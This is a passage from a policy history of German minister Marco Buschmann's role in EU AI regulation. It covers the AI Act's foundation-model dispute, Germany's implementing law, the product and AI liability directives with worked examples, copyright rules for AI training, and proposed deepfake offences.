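The agreement still needed the member states' approval, and Germany had not promised its vote. At the committee meeting, Wissing said he wanted a European solution, but that Europe should not become the most strictly regulated market. He said he would examine the written text "not uncritically". Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU liked this position but doubted it had influenced the negotiations, because the two lead ministries had not mentioned it in their report. Wissing denied any friction and said Germany had spoken with one voice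 in the Telecommunications Council.

In December, Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a department head in the Justice Ministry, was asked about an earlier remark by Wissing that the Act's failure would be less dramatic than a bad law. He answered that Wissing had set that direction for the whole government and that it naturally still applied. He added that the ministries would have to check the full text together once they had it. Meyer-Cabri thus aligned Buschmann's ministry with Wissing's caution but did not commit it to rejecting the deal. Brantner thanked the Justice Ministry for its excellent cooperation.

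In mid-January, France and Germany said they wanted to reopen the question of general-purpose AI because they feared for their own AI companies, according to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence*. The renewed doubts worried even the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), an industry group that had sided with Berlin in November. On 26 January it criticised the Act's definition of AI but asked whether the Act's failure would do more damage (KI Bundesverband, 2024). With European elections and a new Commission ahead, companies might face months of uncertainty about using AI in their products.

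On 30 January the economics and justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Table.Media reported that Wissing had given up his opposition, which allowed the government to agree on a common position. Wissing called the outcome "an acceptable compromise" and said, without giving details, that he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized businesses (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers 2024, *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*). Four sources told the reporters that the FDP had dropped its objections.

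Buschmann's offices put him on both sides of the dispute. He was one of the FDP's four ministers, and the party had held up the approval that his ministry helped to announce. The reports attribute the resistance to Wissing or to the FDP as a whole, and none describes Buschmann as a blocker or a mediator. The announcement is weak evidence of his earlier view, because the two ministries made it only after Wissing had yielded. He may have wanted the agreement all along, or he may have shared Wissing's doubts and let him voice them.

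### Buschmann's statement of 2 February 2024

Buschmann stated his own position on 2 February, when the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text in Coreper. In a press release by Habeck's ministry, BMWK (2024), he called it "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe". He said that the Act "strikes the right balance between innovation and protection from risks" and that Europe had become a pioneer. Unlike Wissing three days earlier, he did not present the result as a compromise he had reluctantly accepted.

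He added that the EU must monitor and evaluate developments in AI, since only this would preserve the right balance. Such monitoring could justify stricter duties if models became more dangerous, or fewer if the rules held companies back. The demand also fits his proposal from the previous summer for regular checks on whether rules were still necessary, though he did not make that connection.

Buschmann kept his statement general and did not mention foundation models, the threshold, the quarrel of the previous weeks or bureaucracy, his usual complaint about European law. Habeck, the Green minister, was the one who promised alongside him to keep structures "lean and free from red tape". In the release, the ministries credit the government's advocacy with keeping the duties for general-purpose models limited and simple, but they do not quote Buschmann saying so. His statement also had a diplomatic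 purpose, since he made it on the day of a vote his government had just agreed on. It shows that he publicly endorsed the Act, including its rules for foundation models, but not that he would have written it that way.

### The FDP's demand of 2025

A year later, the FDP wanted to undo part of what Buschmann had endorsed. On 10 February 2025, shortly before the federal election and during an international AI summit in Paris, its parliamentary leader Christian Dürr demanded that the Act go back to the "assembly hall". In the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025), he called for a general exemption for foundation models, so that only finished products would fall under the law. He argued that business models should come first and regulation afterwards.

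Dürr's demand was more radical than Germany's position of November 2023, which had accepted compulsory model cards. He also demanded that research and development stay free of regulatory requirements. But the two lead ministries had already listed this among their successes in February 2024, explaining that the Act covered products and not research and development. Dürr did not say what the existing exemption lacked.

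Buschmann had been the FDP's general secretary since December, so he shared responsibility for its campaign. But the statement was Dürr's, and Buschmann is not known to have endorsed or opposed it. His call for monitoring left room for revising the Act, but a general exemption for foundation models is hard to reconcile with his praise for the balance it had struck. DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had unsettled the industry, and the American investment plans Dürr cited had since changed the competitive argument, but it is unclear whether they changed Buschmann's mind.

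### Enforcement in Brussels and Germany

The EU did not exempt foundation models. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form similar to a model card. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But companies that don't sign must still fulfil the Act's duties and show in some other way that they do, which answers Hacker's objection that companies can walk away.

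The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not impose fines during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The year without fines resembles the observation period Germany had wanted, but the legislators set its end date in advance and did not make penalties depend on repeated breaches.

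Germany's own law deals with the rest of the Act. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. Karsten Wildberger, who heads the digital ministry created in 2025, presented the bill to parliament in March 2026. In his speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Wildberger (2026) told of a Munich founder who had found her first customer in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and simpler. The story resembles the FDP's argument, but a national law cannot lighten the duties the EU has imposed.

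The Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June 2026, and on 10 July the state governments decided not to send it to mediation, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The published text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor. The financial regulator and existing product safety authorities remain responsible for their own fields. The Bundesnetzagentur must also run at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision. The three-party coalition had pressed in Brussels for rules on such sandboxes.

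An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur supervises high-risk AI in areas including law enforcement, migration and the courts. It consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents, takes no instructions and reports to the Bundestag every year. But it may not review whether the police met the conditions for using facial recognition in a particular case, and no authority can fine a public body. Companies can be fined up to €50,000 if, for example, they fail to explain certain high-risk AI decisions to the people affected. Meyer-Seitz, one of Buschmann's officials, had asked for stronger rights of this kind in 2022.

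The law applies to AI systems, not the models underneath them. At a Science Media Center briefing on the bill, Hacker explained that the Commission and its AI Office continue to supervise general-purpose models. He welcomed the attempt to give companies a single point of contact in Germany. The internet industry association eco (2026) was pleased that Germany had added no requirements of its own but criticised the new coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which cannot give other authorities instructions. If they interpret the Act differently, the centre can only try to reconcile their interpretations.

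## Liability, copyright and deepfakes, 2022–2026

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies whose AI breaks the rules, but the fines do not compensate people the AI has harmed. Compensation falls under liability law, which Buschmann's ministry was responsible for. On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. Unlike a regulation such as the AI Act, a directive requires member states to change their own laws.

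### The two liability proposals

The new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985. Manufacturers already had to pay for harm caused by defective products even if they had not been careless, but lawyers disputed whether software on its own was a product. The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product.

The AI Liability Directive dealt with fault-based claims, in which someone has to pay because they broke a duty of care. It would have changed only the rules of proof, leaving national law to decide who owes compensation and for what. The European Commission's *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022) justifies this change on the grounds that AI can be so complex and opaque that victims cannot find out who was at fault, or cannot afford to.

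Article 3 would have allowed a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant evidence, even before a lawsuit, if the victim had a plausible claim and had already asked for the evidence without success. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken its duty of care.

Article 4 concerned causation. A victim of an AI system has to connect the defendant's fault to the system's output, and the output to the harm. The court would have presumed the first connection if the victim had established a relevant fault that was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The victim would still have had to prove the second. Defendants could have rebutted both presumptions.

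### A pedestrian and a delivery robot

If a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist, she can sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. She has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

Germany's bill to implement the directive, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), would make her claim easier to prove. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make it plausible, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if she shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries or that an obvious malfunction hurt her. Once a defect is established, the court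 presumes that it caused any injury typical of it. If the technology is still too complex for her to prove her case, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is probable.

The manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science and technology at the relevant time. With software, that time may be long after the sale, because a manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control of the product. It can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update.

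The AI Liability Directive would have mattered more if the robot had no defect but the delivery company had misused it. A European Commission question-and-answer page gives the similar example of a parcel drone operator who ignores the instructions for use. If the pedestrian had proved that the company sent the robot outside the area it was designed for, the court could have presumed that this breach caused the robot to steer into her. Under the Commission's draft, a failure to register with an authority would not have been enough, because registration does not affect how a machine steers.

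Her position would also have depended on the robot's risk level under the AI Act. If the robot was not high-risk, Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have given her no access to evidence, and the court would have presumed causation only if it found this excessively difficult for her to prove.

### A job applicant and screening software

Suppose that software ranks a qualified applicant near the bottom because its developer trained it on biased data, and the employer never reads her application. The Product Liability Directive gives her almost no right to compensation. It covers only death and injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data, so she cannot claim her missed salary under it. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but she would have to show that a defect in the software had made her ill.

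The AI Liability Directive could have covered her loss. Recruitment software is high-risk, so she could have asked a court for evidence from both the provider and the employer. She would have had to prove that the provider had breached certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data quality. Proof that the employer had ignored the instructions or fed the system unsuitable data would have been enough for a claim against it. The court could then have presumed that the breach had caused her low ranking.

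A rejected applicant would still have had to prove that the ranking caused her loss, which is hard if several hundred people applied. She would also have needed a claim under German law, whose general rules rarely compensate purely financial losses. Anti-discrimination law gives rejected applicants a claim against the employer and already eases their burden of proof. But if the software had rejected her because it could not read the layout of her CV, she would probably have had no claim, even with the directive.

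| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Defective product, without fault | Breach of a duty of care |
| Main defendants | Manufacturers; importers and others if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Providers and users of AI |
| Claimant must prove | Defect, damage and the link between them | Breach, damage and that the AI's output caused the damage |
| Court may presume | Defect, causal link or both | Breach, if the defendant withholds evidence; link between breach and output |
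| Losses | Injury, death, private property and data | Those that national law compensates |
| Pedestrian | Can claim from the manufacturer | Easier proof against a careless operator |
| Applicant | No claim for lost pay | Easier proof, if national law gives her a claim |

### Too strict or too weak

The Commission presented liability rules as a way to help AI spread. It cited a 2020 survey in which 43 per cent of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, the highest share for any such obstacle. This supports clearer rules but not necessarily stricter ones, since a company that names liability may be worried about having to pay.

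German industry saw little need for a second directive. According to the Lobbyregister's *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024), the industry federation BDI asked the government to press in the Council for an end to the negotiations. Opponents could point out that the new product liability rules already covered AI and that the AI Act would soon impose its own duties. The directive also risked over-compliance, because a provider that cannot predict which breach a court will link to a later harm may test and document far more than the law requires, or keep the product off the market. The Commission had limited this risk by tying claims against providers of high-risk systems to specific duties in the AI Act.

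Philipp Hacker, who later criticised Germany's plan for self-regulation, called the proposals "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023) because victims would have to rely on access to evidence and a few narrow presumptions. He also considered the contrast between the two directives fictional because he thought liability under the product rules was only "supposedly strict". A claimant has to show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which can come close to showing that somebody designed it badly.

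Hacker proposed a single regulation that would distinguish between two kinds of high-risk AI. He wanted truly strict liability for systems that should not harm anyone, such as self-driving vehicles. For systems that inevitably disadvantage some people because their purpose is to rank and reject, such as credit scoring, he proposed only rebuttable presumptions of a defect and of causation. The delivery robot would fall into the first group and the screening software into the second. The distinction is useful because an employer could not hire anyone if it had to compensate every applicant it rejected. Hacker also wanted to apply high-risk rules to foundation models only where someone used them for a high-risk purpose, which was closer to Berlin's later position than one might expect from his criticism of self-regulation.

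The justice ministers of the German states disagreed with Hacker on strict liability. In a resolution, their joint conference, the Justizministerkonferenz, welcomed that the Commission had left the foundations of national liability law alone and had not proposed new strict liability for the makers and operators of AI. Buschmann did not help write the resolution.

### Buschmann's record and the end of the AI Liability Directive

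Buschmann's own view of the two proposals is poorly documented. The coalition agreement had promised to define liability rules for AI but did not settle how strict they should be. His view is also hard to infer from his general principles. As a liberal who disliked prior approval, he might have favoured liability after harm occurs, but wide duties to disclose evidence would add to the burdens he complained about.

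The Council adopted the new Product Liability Directive at a meeting of justice and interior ministers on 10 and 11 October 2024 (Rat der Europäischen Union, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2024), four weeks before Buschmann left office. But the member states never agreed on a position on the AI Liability Directive, so there was no comparable vote on it.

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. The announcement came within days of the FDP's demand to reopen the AI Act, but Buschmann had been out of government for three months. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October.

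In *Wilder Westen nach der Rücknahme der KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, the lawyers Meyer and Krumm (2025) used delivery drones to ask whether the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive had created a "Wild West". For physical injuries, that would be an exaggeration. An injured pedestrian keeps her claim against the manufacturer and can still sue a careless operator under ordinary German law. A job applicant loses more, because the directive would have been her main route to the provider's evidence. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of certain high-risk AI decisions, but that explanation comes from the employer and doesn't give the applicant access to the provider's records.

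### Germany's new product liability law

Buschmann's successors had until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into German law. The Justice Ministry under Stefanie Hubig (SPD) led work on the bill, which the government sent to the Bundestag in February 2026 as the first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. The bill abolished both the €500 deductible for property damage and the overall cap on a manufacturer's liability for injuries.

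The bill also addresses small companies' fear, raised in the dispute over foundation models, of paying for faults in models they had not built. If a manufacturer builds in a defective component that makes its product defective, the makers of both are liable. Components include software, so a victim should be able to sue the developer of a faulty model directly. The developer is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a business remains exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

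Business associations objected to the cost. DIHK (2025), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, warned that easier proof and unlimited liability would make products more expensive and weaken innovation. It also saw the new rules, together with collective lawsuits, as a step towards conditions like those in the United States. In January 2026 the states addressed the burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, in the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The government estimated that the disclosure rules would cost companies about €26,000 a year in total. This estimate leaves out what companies will pay in damages and insurance, so it does not refute the associations' objection. But the directive leaves member states little room to depart from its rules, so most of these complaints came too late.

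The law modernising product liability has passed. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag would vote on 8 October, and the coalition confirmed the result that week in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules apply from 9 December 2026, but the old law continues to govern products already on the market by then. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the courts will have to decide when a software error entitles someone to damages.

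Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products sold after 9 December. The *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026) corrected this to after 8 December. Germany's bill already used the corrected date.

### Copyright and generative AI

Developers of generative AI copy enormous numbers of texts, pictures and songs to train their models, usually without asking the authors. In Germany, whether this is legal depends mainly on section 44b of the Copyright Act, in force since 2021. It permits copying lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to find patterns and correlations. Rights holders can opt out, but for works available online they must do so in machine-readable form. A separate exception for scientific research allows no opt-out.

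Buschmann's ministry explained in public guidance in spring 2024 that, in its view, section 44b can cover AI training. Authors' organisations objected that legislators had written the exception before ChatGPT and had not meant to allow AI systems that compete with the people whose work they use. The first part is only half right, because the German legislators had mentioned machine learning in their explanatory notes. The second part is stronger, because a model trained on a million novels may replace novelists in a way that searching those novels for patterns does not.

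The ministry applied the existing definition of a work, a "personal intellectual creation", to AI output. A picture generated by AI from a short prompt therefore has no copyright. A person who uses AI as a tool and shapes the result creatively can still be its author, but the law doesn't specify how much human input is required.

Courts have since confirmed part of the ministry's view and limited it. In September 2024 the regional court in Hamburg ruled that the research exception allowed LAION, a non-profit organisation, to copy a photographer's picture while building a dataset for AI training. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich decided a case that the music rights society GEMA had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. The judges accepted that the mining exception can cover copies made to prepare for training. But they found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and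 could reproduce them, and that the exception did not cover this.

### Online abuse and deepfakes

In April 2023 Buschmann's ministry published plans for a law against "digital violence". The law would have made it easier for victims to obtain the IP addresses of people who abused them online, and would have let courts block the accounts of repeat offenders. The plans were not specifically about AI, but they would have helped people targeted with faked images.

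In an interview that month with Daniela Vates and Markus Decker (2023, also published as *BUSCHMANN-Interview*), Buschmann said that anyone bullied, insulted or defamed online must be able to fight back. But he called blocking an account a severe intrusion into fundamental rights that had to be strictly proportionate. Under the plans, a judge would have had to approve the block, and the account holder would have been told. When the interviewers objected that offenders could open new accounts, he replied that followers were an important currency and a new account would not have the same reach.

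That answer works against an abuser with a large audience, but less well against someone who sends a fake nude picture to a victim's colleagues, because the sender can use a new account with no followers. The victim then needs the sender's identity, but the provider may already have deleted the data, as can also happen with quick freeze. Buschmann's plans had not become a government bill when the coalition collapsed.

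The states wanted a specific criminal offence for deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or sound recordings that AI has created or altered. In July 2024 the Bundesrat adopted a bill proposed by Bavaria. People who shared deepfakes that violated someone's personality rights would have faced up to two years in prison, or up to five in serious cases, such as making the deepfakes public. The bill made exceptions for purposes such as art, science and reporting.

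The federal government, not the Justice Ministry alone, replied that it shared the concern but doubted that a new offence was necessary, since existing law already covered many cases. Spreading a deepfake may be defamation or violate the rules on publishing someone's picture. Supporters of the bill answered that these offences are scattered and were written for other situations. For example, prosecutors have to ask whether a fake picture counts as a false factual claim, even though the victim's complaint is that somebody has put her face on a naked body.

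The Bundesrat's bill lapsed with the end of the parliamentary term, and the states introduced it again in July 2025. By then the CDU/CSU and SPD had promised in their coalition agreement to pass a law against digital violence and close gaps in the criminal law, including for deepfakes. In early 2026 Hubig announced her own bill, which would cover sexualised deepfakes. An EU directive on violence against women, adopted in May 2024 while Buschmann was minister, requires Germany and the other member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, at least where this is likely to cause them serious harm.
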